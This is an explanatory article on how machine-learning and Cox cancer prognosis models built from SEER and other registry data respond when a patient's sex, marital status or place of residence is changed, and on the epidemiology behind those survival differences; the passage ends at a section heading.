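# Sensitivity of machine-learning cancer prognoses to sex, marital status and place of residence

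## How does a cancer prognosis model work, and which personal details does it use?

A cancer prognosis model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's chance of being alive at a given time after diagnosis, most often five years. Researchers build these models from the records of past patients. The inputs include facts about the tumour, such as its size and how far it has spread, and usually facts about the treatment. Many models also use demographic and geographic inputs, such as sex, marital status and the type of county the patient lives in. Changing one of these can change the predicted survival even though the tumour is the same, and people disagree about whether it should.

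Much of the American work uses data from the Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results programme (SEER), a set of regional cancer registries run by the US National Cancer Institute. SEER's 17-registry file from the November 2025 submission covers 26.5% of the US population and has one record for each of about 10.9 million tumours diagnosed between 2000 and 2023. A wider file covers 21 registries and nearly half the population, but has fewer fields, and its basic version lacks marital status.

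### From a registry record to a five-year figure

A hypothetical 72-year-old widow in rural Iowa is diagnosed in 2012 with colon cancer that has already spread to nearby lymph nodes. Registry staff copy her age, sex, marital status, tumour site and stage, and surgery from her medical record. Other fields, defined in SEER's *November 2025 Data Submission Research Plus Data Items*, describe what happened next. "Survival months" counts the time from diagnosis to death or last follow-up. "Vital status" shows whether she was alive at the study's cut-off date, so a patient who dies after that date still counts as alive. The cause of death comes from the death certificate.

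Researchers then have to turn this record into an outcome that a model can learn. In *Stage-Specific Cancer Survival Prediction Enriched by Explainable Machine Learning*, Poorhasani and Iancu (2026) did this for colorectal, stomach and liver cancers diagnosed between 2004 and 2015. They labelled patients "survived" if they had at least 60 survival months and were still alive, and "not survived" if the cancer killed them before month 60. They excluded everybody else, along with records missing a value for any of their 18 inputs, which include sex, race and marital status.

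They then trained four kinds of classifier for each stage of disease: logistic regression and three methods that combine many decision trees, each a series of yes/no questions about the inputs. They tested the classifiers with cross-validation, which splits the records into parts, trains the model on all but one, and predicts the outcomes in the part left out. When the widow's record is in that part, the model gives a probability, say 69%, that she was alive at five years, and the researchers can compare this with what happened. For a new patient, a doctor would enter the same fields to get a probability.

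The excluded patients include people who died of something else within five years and, as the rule is written, people who died after month 60, even though they were alive at five years. They also include patients whose records stop before month 60 while they are still alive. Statisticians call such records censored, meaning that the patient is known only to have lived at least that long. Most censoring in SEER happens because the data end on a fixed date, according to *Time-Varying Associations of Patient and Tumor Characteristics with Cancer Survival* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2024).

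Excluding censored records can bias the result. If, out of 100 patients, 40 die of their cancer in the first two years, 20 drop out of observation alive during the fourth year, and 40 are alive at year five, excluding the 20 dropouts gives a five-year survival rate of 40 out of 80, or 50%. But those 20 had outlived all 40 patients who died. The standard Kaplan–Meier method counts each patient until their record ends. At each death, it multiplies the running survival estimate by the share of patients under observation who survived, which gives 60% in this example.

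The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival curve S(t), the probability that a patient lives longer than time t. The curve starts at 1 and never rises. Five-year survival is the curve's value at t = 5 years.

A prognosis model may predict overall survival, which counts death from any cause, or cancer-specific survival, which counts only death from the cancer and usually treats other deaths as censored. Roberts and colleagues studied roughly 756,000 men with prostate cancer, of whom about 54,000 died of the cancer and 116,000 of something else. For an older man with that diagnosis, five-year overall survival and five-year cancer-specific survival therefore measure quite different things.

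### The Cox model and its relatives

Most survival models work through the hazard, which is the rate of death at a given moment among the patients still alive. The Cox model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, assumes that each patient's hazard is a baseline hazard multiplied by a fixed factor:

h(t|x) = h0(t) × exp(bx)

Here x stands for the patient's inputs and b for the weights that the model learns from the data. Because survival is what remains after the hazard has acted from diagnosis to time t, the same multiplier becomes a power of the baseline survival curve S0(t):

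S(t|x) = S0(t)^exp(bx)

For a yes/no input, the exponential of the weight is a hazard ratio, which is the death rate among "yes" patients divided by the rate among "no" patients when all other inputs are equal.

Some made-up numbers show how the widow's 69% could arise. Let the baseline patient be a married man in his sixties, in a metropolitan county, with a tumour confined to the colon and a five-year survival of 90%. Let the hazard ratios be 2.0 for spread to the lymph nodes, 1.5 for being over 70, 0.9 for being female, 1.2 for being widowed and 1.1 for living outside a metropolitan area. Their product is about 3.56, and 0.90 to the power 3.56 is 0.69. Marital status and county enter the sum in exactly the same way as the lymph nodes do, only with smaller factors. (How many percentage points a given hazard ratio is worth depends on the rest of the patient's profile.)

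The convenient assumption that each factor's effect stays constant over time is often wrong. Roberts and colleagues studied 14 cancer sites and let the hazard ratios vary over up to 14 years after diagnosis. Stage had the largest association with survival, but for most cancers its hazard ratio shrank considerably in patients who had already lived several years. Men generally had a higher hazard of cancer death than women, but the difference was smaller than those for stage or age. In colon, rectal and thyroid cancer and in melanoma, the difference between the sexes often became clear only one or two years after diagnosis. It faded in lung cancer, and there was no clear difference in liver or head and neck cancer. A standard Cox model gives each input a single weight, so its weight for sex is at best an average over the follow-up period.

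Random survival forests, which Hemant Ishwaran and colleagues introduced in 2008, do not give each input a fixed multiplier. The method grows hundreds of decision trees, each on a random resample of the patients. At every branch, the algorithm considers a few randomly chosen inputs and picks the split that best separates patients who die early from those who live longer. Each tree ends in small groups of similar patients, and the method estimates a survival curve for each group from its deaths and censored records. To predict a new patient's survival, it finds the patient's group in every tree and averages those groups' curves. A forest can detect patterns, such as marital status mattering for men over 75 but hardly for anyone else, that a Cox model misses unless its developer adds the combination by hand. However, no single hazard ratio summarizes how the forest uses marital status.

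Boosted-tree models build decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and use their total in place of the term bx in the Cox formula. Nalela, Rao and Rao (2026), in *Explainable AI for Predicting Mortality Risk in Metastatic Cancer*, compared such a model with an ordinary Cox model on data from 25,775 patients with 27 tumour types at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre. The boosted model had a C-index of 0.70 and the ordinary one 0.66.

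### Ranking patients and getting the percentage right

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pair is comparable if the data show who died first. A patient who died at month 10 is comparable with one censored at month 24, but not with one censored at month 6, who may have died before or after month 10. The gain that Nalela and colleagues report amounts to about four more correctly ordered pairs per hundred.

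The C-index does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed survival. If a model is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 patients given a 60% chance of survival should survive. For example, a model might give three groups of 100 patients five-year survival chances of 90%, 70% and 50%, when 70, 50 and 30 of them, respectively, are alive at five years. The model ranks the groups correctly, but every prediction is 20 points too high. Subtracting 20 points from each prediction would correct the calibration without changing the C-index.

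This happens easily in practice because some common training steps distort the percentages. When one outcome is much rarer than the other, developers often give the rarer one more weight. Poorhasani and Iancu tried settings that count one class three or five times as heavily as the other. With a weight of five on survivors, a group in which 20 of 100 patients survive is treated in training as 100 survivors and 80 deaths, so a true 20% comes out as about 56% unless somebody corrects it afterwards. They chose among the settings by AUC, the share of survivor and non-survivor pairs ranked in the right order, which cannot detect this distortion because it depends only on order. Nalela and colleagues trained their classifiers (though not their survival models) on a set resampled to 10,169 living and 10,169 deceased patients, which raises the same problem.

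How much this matters depends on the use. Nalela and colleagues mention counselling patients, deciding how aggressively to treat, allocating scarce resources and designing trials. Researchers who want equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients in each arm of a trial need little more than a good ranking. A patient who asks her oncologist how long she has needs an accurate figure, as does one weighing months of chemotherapy against a modest gain. Near the end of life, the relevant part of the survival curve is much earlier than five years. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for hospice care when doctors certify a life expectancy of six months or less, and many trials in advanced cancer accept only patients whose doctors expect them to live about three months or longer. With cut-offs like these, even a small change in the prediction could affect whether a patient qualifies.

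### What the registries record, and about whom

The other large American source is the National Cancer Database, which collects records from accredited hospitals, whereas SEER collects them from whole regions. The two hold similar personal details, but some of these describe only the area where the patient lives.

| Field | SEER | National Cancer Database | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Patient |
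| Race and ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Patient |
| Marital status at diagnosis | Yes | Not among the fields that studies list | Patient |
| Insurance | No longer released | Yes | Patient |
| Income | Median of the county | Median of the ZIP code | Area |
| Rural-urban category | County | County | Area |

Even the fields recorded for each individual patient have limitations. SEER (2021) codes marital status as single, married (including common-law marriage), separated, divorced, widowed, or unmarried or domestic partner. The entry is fixed at diagnosis, so a patient whose husband dies a month later is still recorded as married. Poorhasani and Iancu treat the field as ordinal, which is odd because the categories have no natural order. Race in the National Cancer Database comes from the medical record, and *Associations of Medicaid Expansion With Insurance Coverage, Stage at Diagnosis, and Treatment*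 points out that hospitals determine it in different ways that the database does not record.

The SEER submissions from November 2012 to November 2018 included insurance. According to SEER's *Insurance Recode* page, most patients aged 65 and over who were recorded as uninsured were eligible for Medicare. The National Cancer Database still includes insurance, but only the primary insurance at diagnosis and no later changes, according to *Socioeconomic Factors and Survival of Multiple Myeloma Patients*.

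Neither SEER nor the National Cancer Database records a patient's own income. SEER estimates income from official statistics and links it to each case by county of residence, as its *County Attributes* page describes, so a surgeon and a farm labourer in the same county get the same SEER income. The National Cancer Database matches the patient's ZIP code to census survey data, as *Exploring the complexity and spectrum of racial/ethnic disparities in colon cancer management* explains. Yet published studies often list income among the patients' own characteristics, as *The effect of marital status on cervical cancer related prognosis* does. Raising the income input to see how one patient's prediction changes in effect moves her to a richer county without changing what she earns.

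The rural-urban code runs from 1, for counties in metropolitan areas of a million people or more, to 9, for counties with almost no urban population and no metropolitan neighbour. According to SEER's *About Rural-Urban Continuum Codes* page, a town needed 2,500 people to count as urban until 2023, and now needs 5,000 people or 2,000 housing units. If a county borders a metropolitan area and its only town has 3,000 people, it would have had code 6 under the old rules and would normally have code 8 under the new ones, even if its population had not changed.

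### Why "non-clinical" is a disputed label

Sex is a clinical input as well as a social one, although developers sometimes group it with marital status and place of residence as "non-clinical". It determines which organs a person has and affects hormones and how the body handles some drugs, and doctors routinely take it into account. It also shapes social circumstances, such as how soon someone sees a doctor and who looks after them at home. A model receives sex as a single field and cannot separate the biological influences from the social ones. In SEER data, that field records transgender patients under their sex at birth where the registry has coded it.

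A postcode has no direct biological effect, so any predictive value must come from factors associated with the place, such as income, smoking, air quality or distance to a hospital. Marital status is more like a postcode than like sex in this respect. The ASCO Post's *Can Saying ‘I Do’ Reduce Cancer Risk?* reports on research by Pinheiro and colleagues, who call it a "social indicator" that works through social and behavioural pathways, though their study concerns cancer risk, not survival.

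Indirect influences can still be clinically important. An oncologist planning six weeks of daily radiotherapy has good reason to ask how far away the patient lives and whether anyone can drive her. All three inputs are "non-clinical" in the sense that they are not facts about the tumour, but sex is relevant to care, and marital status and place of residence probably are too.

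## How far does predicted survival move when one input is changed?

The most direct way to find out is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose that a patient has a personal detail a, such as being married, and that x stands for all her other inputs. The altered-input test replaces a with another value a', such as being widowed, and records the change in predicted survival at time t:

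D(t) = S(t | x, a') − S(t | x, a)

With a language model, the tester changes the input by editing the patient's description. If D is −0.05 at five years, the altered patient's predicted survival is five percentage points lower. D is zero at diagnosis, when every patient is alive, and is usually small again once the model predicts that almost everyone has died. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), a review, warns that reducing a survival curve to one number loses a lot of information, so it is better to compute D at several times.

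To get an average for n patients, the tester gives all of them the value a', then gives all of them the value a, and averages the differences:

mean D(t) = (1/n) × Σ [S(t | x_i, a') − S(t | x_i, a)]

marginaleffects' *Survival Analysis*, a tutorial for a statistics package, does this for 2,982 breast cancer patients from Rotterdam. The altered input is hormone treatment, which has a hazard ratio of 1.34 in a Cox model that also includes age and tumour grade. The model predicts that 51% of the women would be alive after 4,000 days if none had received the treatment and 41% if all had, an average change of −10 points.

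The women treated with hormones may have had worse cancers, since doctors did not assign the treatment at random and the model leaves out the number of affected lymph nodes. The result therefore does not mean that the hormones caused any deaths. An altered-input test measures how the model uses a field. Reading the result as the effect of changing that fact in the patient's life requires further assumptions.

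Averages can also hide differences between patients. When the tutorial lets the effect of treatment vary with tumour grade, the change is −2 points for grade 2 and −12 for grade 3. The confidence interval for the difference between these changes is −25 to +5 points, so the data do not establish that the effect differs by grade. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, which averaging the absolute changes avoids. If recording patients as married added six points for men and took six from women, the average change in an evenly split group would be zero, although every prediction had moved.

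### The rule for a Cox model

In a Cox model, predicted survival is S0(t)^exp(bx), so the test reduces to simple arithmetic. Changing an input with hazard ratio h multiplies that exponent by h and leaves everything else as it was. If p is the original predicted survival, the new prediction is

S0(t)^(exp(bx) × h) = (S0(t)^exp(bx))^h = p^h

and so D = p^h − p. The tester needs only the original prediction and the hazard ratio. The table uses h = 1.25, the ratio that *Marital status and survival of patients with kidney cancer* gives for widowed patients compared with married ones.

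| Original prediction | Altered prediction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.8% | −1.2 |
| 60% | 52.8% | −7.2 |
| 40% | 31.8% | −8.2 |
| 10% | 5.6% | −4.4 |

A given hazard ratio h lowers predicted survival p by the most percentage points for patients in the middle of the scale. The largest drop is at p = h^(−1/(h−1)), which is 41% for a ratio of 1.25 and approaches 37% as the ratio nears 1. Near the ends of the scale, the drop in points is small, but the relative change can still be large. At the top of the table, expected deaths rise from 5 to 6.2 per hundred patients, an increase of nearly a quarter. At the bottom, the expected number of survivors almost halves.

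The hypothetical widow in Iowa had a predicted five-year survival of 69%. Listing her as married would raise it to 73%, since widowhood has a hazard ratio of 1.2. Changing only her county to a metropolitan one would raise it to 71%, and changing only her sex to male would lower it to 66%. If the cancer had not spread to her lymph nodes, which has a hazard ratio of 2.0, the prediction would be 83%.

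Suppose a trial accepts only patients with at least a 50% predicted chance of surviving two years. With a ratio of 1.25, every patient whose original prediction lies between 50% and 57.4% falls below the cut-off. A patient at 50.4% would fall below it with a ratio of only 1.012. The number of patients who cross the cut-off therefore depends on both the size of the ratio and how many patients have predictions close to it.

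A tester can also choose a prediction, such as the cut-off, and search for the smallest change to a patient's inputs that would produce it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* describes this method, called "counterfactual explanations". For a Cox model, the search is a convex optimization problem, which standard algorithms solve reliably.

### Models without a fixed multiplier

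In a random survival forest, changing an input can affect the prediction only through trees where the patient's path meets a split on that input. In the other trees, she stays in the same group of patients. If the change sends her down a different branch, she meets different splits and may end up in a very different group. A split on marital status that comes below a split on age affects only patients on one side of the age cutoff. With a numeric input such as county income, the prediction stays the same until the value crosses a split point, then jumps.

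Neural networks usually respond more smoothly, but they combine inputs in non-linear ways, so the size of the change in predicted survival still depends on the rest of the patient's record.

If p is the original predicted survival and p' the prediction after one input is changed, ln p' / ln p is the hazard ratio that would produce the change. This ratio is the same for every patient at every time in a Cox model but can vary in a forest or a neural network, so its variation shows how far a model departs from a fixed multiplier on the hazard.

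*Personalized Prognostic Models for Oncology* (Dooling, Kim and colleagues, 2016) reports the fullest test of how predicted survival moves when a personal detail is changed. The team trained random forests and neural networks on SEER records of colon, lung and breast cancer. They split each patient's follow-up into months and trained the models to estimate the chance of dying in each month. This turned 113,072 colon cancer patients into about 4.2 million rows. Multiplying the monthly chances of surviving gives the survival curve.

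For one example patient with lung cancer that had spread, they tried all four combinations of sex and marital status:

| Patient | Forest, 6 months | Forest, 12 months | Network, 6 months | Network, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married man | 53% | 27% | 42% | 24% |
| Single man | 35% | 18% | 40% | 22% |
| Married woman | 55% | 31% | 44% | 26% |
| Single woman | 50% | 27% | 42% | 24% |

Changing the man from married to single lowers the forest's six-month survival prediction by 18 percentage points and the network's by two. The implied hazard ratios are about 1.65 and 1.06. For the woman, the forest's ratio is only about 1.16, while the network's is again about 1.06. For this patient, the network therefore behaves much like a Cox model, while in the forest the effect of marital status depends heavily on sex. At five years, the models predict survival of 4% or less for all four versions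 of the patient, so changing sex or marital status can move a prediction by at most four points.

The two models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.772 and 0.765 for six-month survival in lung cancer, and their predicted probabilities fell on the same side of 50% for 86% of test patients. Yet one model was nine times as sensitive as the other to this man's marital status, which a developer could not have learned from those figures. Dooling and colleagues count a patient as a predicted survivor if the probability is at least 50%. By that rule, the forest predicts that the married man will be alive at six months and the single man will be dead, while the network predicts that all four versions will be dead.

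The exact figures deserve little weight, though. The example patient's tumour measures 500 mm, too large to fit in a human chest, and the forest has only 25 trees, so a few of them can shift its prediction substantially.

Dooling and colleagues also changed the address entered into their colon cancer network. For a single man of about 70, the predicted chance of surviving five years was 50.4% in Boston and 66.5% in Denver, with everything else unchanged. The implied hazard ratio is 0.60, as strong as that of some treatments. In *Conditional Survival After Resection for Pancreatic Cancer*, chemotherapy raises one example patient's chance of reaching five years, after surviving the first, from 10% to 25%, which also implies a ratio of 0.60. In *Development and validation of prognostic nomogram for T1-3N0M0 non-small cell lung cancer*, a 60-year-old man's five-year survival falls from 78% to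 67% if his operation did not meet a quality standard, a ratio of about 1.6.

The Denver figure is poorly supported. Dooling and colleagues attribute it to documented effects of longitude and elevation, but they cite a television news item about elevation and the risk of getting lung cancer. The registries behind their data also did not cover Massachusetts or Colorado. The network takes location as latitude, longitude and elevation, so it produces a prediction for any address, including places with no patients in its training data. Dooling and colleagues themselves say that a single Bostonian with cancer should not rush to marry and move to Denver.

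Few published tests give percentages for these inputs. In *Interpretable machine learning models for bladder cancer overall survival prediction*, Abudoubari, Tuersun and colleagues (2026) ran an averaged version of such a test on a boosted-tree model built from SEER data. Predicted survival fell faster for unmarried patients, but the paper shows this only as curves. Its Cox analysis gives hazard ratios of 1.30 to 1.34 for the unmarried groups compared with married patients, which would lower a 60% survival prediction to about 51%.

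*auton-survival* (2022), which introduces a software package, reports one neural Cox model trained on breast cancer patients from Greater California and another trained on patients from Louisiana. The adjusted survival curves for the two regions were closer together than the raw Kaplan–Meier curves, which suggests that part of the raw gap came from differences between the two groups of patients.

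Anyone can change one input and compare the predictions if a prognosis model has an online calculator. The calculator in *A Predictive Web-Based Nomogram for Elderly Patients Newly Diagnosed as Uveal Melanoma* gives an unmarried 76-year-old man with this eye cancer a 62% chance of surviving five years, with a confidence interval of 54% to 72%. If the hazard ratio for being unmarried were 1.25, his predicted survival would be 68% if he were married. That is well inside the interval, but this doesn't make the change negligible, because much of the uncertainty is common to both predictions and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The marginaleffects tutorial therefore recommends computing an interval for the difference itself.

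### Why an importance rank is not enough

Far more studies rank the inputs than change them. One common measure for forests is minimal depth, the number of levels down a tree at which an input first appears, averaged over the trees. A lower depth means the input is more important. In one random survival forest with 15 inputs, the minimal depths for overall survival were 1.4 for stage, 2.5 for age, 5.0 for race, 5.9 for county type, 6.4 for marital status, 6.5 for tumour grade and 6.6 for sex, which ranked last.

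Permutation importance instead measures how much worse the predictions become when researchers shuffle one input's values among the patients. In the same forest, shuffling stage raised the prediction error by 0.075. Shuffling marital status raised it by 0.0004 and sex by 0.0001, and shuffling county type made no difference. None of these three results was distinguishable from zero.

Marital status ranks much higher in other models. Alabi, Guntinas-Lichius and colleagues, in *Machine learning for survival outcome in head and neck squamous cell carcinoma*, trained a model on 40,164 SEER patients in which marital status ranked fourth, behind age, the extent of the main tumour and its site, and ahead of surgery. Sex was not in the top eight. Abudoubari and colleagues also rank marital status fourth. In colon cancer models from Kentucky, Adatorwovor et al (2025) list both marital status and geographic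 region among the dominant predictors. *Development and validation of a nomogram integrating marital status*, which covers a cartilage cancer, ranks marital status and sex above tumour size and grade. These rankings are hard to compare because they come from different cancers, sets of inputs and measures.

Even a reliable rank would not show how much one patient's prediction changes. Permutation importance measures lost accuracy across a whole group, and in these studies accuracy mostly means putting patients in the right order. In the bladder cancer data, the hazard ratio is 3.3 for the most advanced stage compared with the earliest, and 1.3 for widowhood. Changing marital status will seldom reverse the order of an early-stage and a late-stage patient, so its measured importance can be very small. Yet a widowed patient with a predicted survival of 60% would have a prediction of about 68%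 if married.

Shuffling also leaves many patients with the value they already had. In the head and neck data, 55% of patients were married, so shuffling marital status would leave about half of patients unchanged. Three quarters were men, so shuffling sex would leave about 62% unchanged. An input with one dominant category can therefore rank low even if changing it would change an individual prediction a lot.

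Abudoubari and colleagues based their ranking on SHAP values, which divide the gap between a patient's predicted risk and the group's average risk among the inputs. SHAP values do not measure how far a prediction moves when one input is changed, either. Most of the bladder cancer patients were married, so the average already largely reflects being married, and a married patient's marital status has only a small SHAP value. Changing her record to "widowed" could still change her prediction considerably.

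### Altered patients who could not exist

A model will return a prediction for almost any combination of inputs, including a woman with prostate cancer. A model for prostate cancer alone does not need sex as an input, but one that covers many cancers may well include it. If a tester changes a prostate patient's sex to female, a Cox model applies a multiplier that it learned from colon, lung and other cancers. The result is meaningless, so testers should leave such patients out of the average.

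Rare combinations of inputs are harder to deal with because they do occur. A Cox model without an age interaction applies the same hazard multiplier for widowhood at 25 as at 80, although nearly all the widows in the data are much closer to 80. Each tree in a forest places a 25-year-old widow in a group that may contain no young widows at all. Dooling and colleagues' breast cancer models include sex, but only about one breast cancer in a hundred occurs in a man. Changing every patient in that dataset to male would produce hundreds of thousands of predictions based on data from only a few thousand men.

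The missing condition, which statisticians call positivity, is that patients of every kind have some chance of having each value of the input. A tester can check it roughly by counting the real patients who resemble each altered patient. If the tester excludes altered patients with too few matches, the average change in predicted survival describes only the patients who remain.

Another problem is that some inputs are linked, such as SEER's county type and county income, which both depend on the patient's address. If the tester changes a remote rural county to a large metropolitan one but leaves the income alone, the altered record describes a metropolitan county with a remote county's median income, which may not exist. Changing only one field can also understate how much the model depends on place. If half the trees in a random forest use county type and the other half use income, changing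 either field might move the prediction by two points, and changing both by four.

Changing county type alone shows how the model uses that field. To compare similar patients in two places, the tester should copy all the area fields from a real county of the other type. Dooling and colleagues' calculators do something like this automatically, since a new address changes latitude, longitude and elevation at once. Their models store marital status as seven yes/no columns, so to change a patient from married to widowed, the tester has to switch "married" off as well as "widowed" on, or the patient will be recorded as both.

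Treatment can be linked to personal details too. If a model includes surgery and the tester changes a patient from widowed to married, her recorded treatment stays the same. If married patients are more likely to have surgery, D will not include the part of the survival difference that is due to surgery. A model that includes marital status but not treatment could show a larger change for the same patient, because marital status would partly stand in for treatment.

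## Why does cancer survival differ by sex, marital status and place of residence?

Prognosis models learn from patient records, in which survival differs by sex, marital status and place of residence. Among patients with the same type and stage of cancer, women die of it at a rate about 12% lower than men, and unmarried patients at a rate roughly 10% to 25% higher than married ones. Rural patients often do worse than urban ones, but that gap varies too much between cancers and countries to summarize in a single figure.

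Patients in one group may have worse survival because they see a doctor later, when the cancer has already spread. They may also get less treatment, respond less well to the same treatment, or be more likely to die of something else. Researchers adjust for stage and treatment to see how much of the survival gap those two factors leave unexplained. A prognosis model with stage and treatment among its inputs makes a similar adjustment when it learns its weights. Anyone checking an altered-input test against real patients should therefore compare such a model with adjusted survival figures, and use raw figures for a model without those inputs.

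### Sex

Stegenborg, Bidstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in cancer incidence and survival*, followed everyone who lived in Denmark between 2004 and 2020. Of about 7.3 million people, 355,339 developed one of 35 types of cancer that affect both sexes. Five-year relative survival, which is the patients' survival divided by that of people of the same sex and age in the general population, was 54.1% for men and 58.3% for women. The estimated rate of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected without cancer, was 9% higher in men. Women did better in 16 of the 35 cancers, men did better in three, and there was no clear difference in the rest.

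| Cancer | Men, 5-year relative survival | Women, 5-year relative survival | Men's excess death rate divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salivary glands | 63.1% | 79.8% | 1.99 |
| Melanoma | 88.3% | 94.1% | 1.86 |
| Brain | 58.9% | 66.1% | 1.24 |
| Lung | 13.5% | 18.9% | 1.17 |
| Colon | 61.0% | 61.6% | 1.02 |
| Connective tissue | 62.1% | 54.4% | 0.79 |
| Bladder | 70.5% | 63.6% | 0.72 |

The survival gap between women and men varies by country. Among Hungarians diagnosed with cancer of the larynx between 2015 and 2019, five-year survival was 57.7% for women and 49.7% for men, according to *Improvements in cancer survival in Hungary*. In Denmark it was about 62% for both sexes. For lung cancer, women had higher survival than men in both countries, by seven percentage points in Hungary and five in Denmark. A model trained in one country could therefore give sex the wrong weight in another,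 at least for some cancers.

#### Life expectancy

Women live longer than men whether or not they have cancer, and this alone makes overall survival depend on sex. Suppose 80% of men and 87% of women aged 75 live another five years, and a certain cancer multiplies both chances by 0.6. Five-year overall survival is then 48% for men and 52% for women. A Cox model trained on overall survival would learn a hazard ratio of about 0.89 for women, even though the cancer is equally deadly for both sexes. Relative survival is 60% for both, because it compares each group with people of its own sex.

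Innos, Padrik and colleagues (2015), in *Sex differences in cancer survival in Estonia*, used relative survival in a country where women live much longer than men. Cancer-specific survival also aims to separate cancer deaths from other deaths but, unlike relative survival, depends on correct death certificates. Relative survival compares patients with the general population, which is a poor comparison for lung cancer patients because most of them have smoked and so also have a higher risk of heart disease. If more male than female patients smoked heavily, some of the men's extra deaths from heart disease will be attributed to cancer.

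Life expectancy matters most in old age, when most cancers occur. In the Danish data, men's excess death rate was 22% higher than women's among patients under 65, but only 1% higher among older patients. If a model of overall survival predicts noticeably better survival for a woman of 80 than for a man of 80, most of that difference may be unrelated to cancer.

#### The mix of cancers

Men and women also get different cancers. Cordero da Luz, Nascimento and colleagues (2023) analysed SEER data on 1.27 million patients in *Survival differences between women and men in the non-reproductive cancers*. Thyroid cancer, which few people die of, accounted for 12.4% of the women's cases and 3.0% of the men's. Liver cancer, which is far more lethal, accounted for 2.3% of the women's cases and 6.0% of the men's. Median cancer-specific survival was 74 months for women and 30 months for men.

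The researchers then paired women with men who resembled them in age, cancer site, stage, surgery, income, county type and several other respects, and excluded patients without a match. There were 72,434 women with thyroid cancer but only 20,902 men, so the matching excluded at least 51,000 of those women. Among the paired patients, median survival was 29 months for women and 23 for men, a gap of six months compared with 44 before matching.

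The hazard ratio for women barely changed, from 0.88 before the pairing to 0.89 after it, because the Cox model had already adjusted for cancer site and the other variables. A model with similar inputs should learn this remaining difference, which would raise a predicted survival of 60% for a man to about 64% for a woman with the same record. Cordero da Luz and colleagues had no data on smoking or other illnesses, which may explain part of the difference.

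#### Stage, treatment and biology

Men tend to have more advanced cancer at diagnosis. After adjusting for age, cancer site and other variables, Cordero da Luz and colleagues found that men had 28% higher odds than women of having stage IV rather than stage I disease. Among patients whose doctors recommended surgery, men had 29% higher odds than women of not having it for reasons other than refusal, though they were slightly less likely to refuse it. Stegenborg and colleagues, who did not adjust for stage or treatment, suggest that men discuss health problems less readily and see a doctor later.

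Biological explanations include sex hormones, sex chromosomes and differences in the immune system and metabolism. The best evidence for hormones is that women's survival advantage is largest before menopause. In Denmark, men's excess death rate was 45% higher than women's among patients under 50, and 6% higher among those 50 and over. *A Pan-Cancer Analysis of Age and Sex Differences in Cancer Incidence* (Selvaraj, Cioffi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 14.5 million American patients. Men in their twenties had 2.19 times the death rate of women the same age, and for most cancers the ratio fell with age.

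The American ratio covers all cancers together, so the mix of cancers inflates it. Cancers of the endocrine system, most of them thyroid cancers, made up a third of women's cases in their twenties and a tenth of men's. But the mix doesn't fully explain the ratio, because among patients in their twenties with endocrine cancers it was even higher, at 3.52. Neither of these studies adjusted for stage. The Korean analysis *Do Female Cancer Patients Display Better Survival Rates Compared with Males?* did, and it still found an advantage for women, which was clearest in young and middle-aged patients and reversed after 75. That pattern fits the hormone explanation, but it could also arise if men and women differed more in smoking or other habits in some generations than in others. The Korean researchers had no smoking data.

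Whatever causes the survival gap between men and women, a model with a single weight for sex will mostly reflect older patients, who make up most of the data. It will probably understate the gap for 35-year-olds.

#### Bladder cancer

Women with bladder cancer have lower survival than men, by about seven percentage points at five years in Denmark. Women more often have advanced disease at diagnosis, but they also do worse at each stage. According to *Sexual dimorphism in bladder cancer*, a review, their five-year survival is 2.8 points lower than men's at stage I and 11.9 points lower at stage IV.

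Late diagnosis may explain more than these figures suggest, because a tumour can grow considerably while remaining in the same stage. In the Nordic countries, men's survival advantage in bladder cancer was 5.5 percentage points at five years, but only 1.5 points among patients who had survived the first year, according to *Survival in Kidney and Bladder Cancers in Four Nordic Countries*. Most of the gap therefore arises in the first year, as expected if women's tumours have had longer to grow before diagnosis. The usual first symptom is blood in the urine. Women are more used to seeing it and may go first to a gynaecologist, who may not look inside the bladder. Doctors are also less likely to refer women than men with this symptom to a urologist, even after adjustment for known risk factors, according to *Biological differences underlying sex and gender disparities in bladder cancer*.

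Some of the difference remains among patients who have had the same operation. *Sex Disparities in Bladder Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment* cites a meta-analysis of 27,912 patients in which women had a hazard ratio of 1.20 after bladder removal.

If a developer trains one model on many cancers and gives sex a single weight, a woman with bladder cancer will get a better prediction than a man with the same record, although registries show that women with bladder cancer have worse survival. The developer can avoid this by fitting the weight separately for each cancer. A Cox weight would still understate women's early disadvantage, because it is an average over the follow-up period.

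### Marital status

In 2013, Ayal Aizer and colleagues compared married and unmarried patients in a study of 734,889 SEER patients with one of the ten cancers that kill the most Americans. At diagnosis, 14% of the married patients and 19% of the unmarried ones had metastatic disease, meaning cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body. After adjustment for age, sex, race and county characteristics, married patients had 0.83 times the odds of metastatic disease. Among patients without metastases, the married ones had 1.53 times the odds of receiving definitive therapy, which is surgery or radiotherapy that aims to cure. Married patients also had a hazard ratio of 0.80 for death from their cancer, after adjustment that also included stage and definitive therapy.

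A ratio of 0.80 for married patients is equivalent to 1.25 for unmarried patients. Men gained more from marriage than women, with ratios of 0.77 for men and 0.84 for women. The difference was large in colorectal cancer (0.66 for men and 0.79 for women) and absent in lung cancer (0.85 for both). Stegenborg and colleagues also found that living alone was worse for men's survival than for women's in Denmark.

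Aizer's team also noted that in five of the cancers, marriage had a stronger association with survival than chemotherapy had in published research. For head and neck cancer, the ratios were 0.67 for marriage and 0.87 for chemotherapy. The comparison is biased in favor of marriage because the chemotherapy figures come largely from randomized trials, whereas people who marry may have been healthier or richer to begin with.

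#### How much runs through stage and treatment

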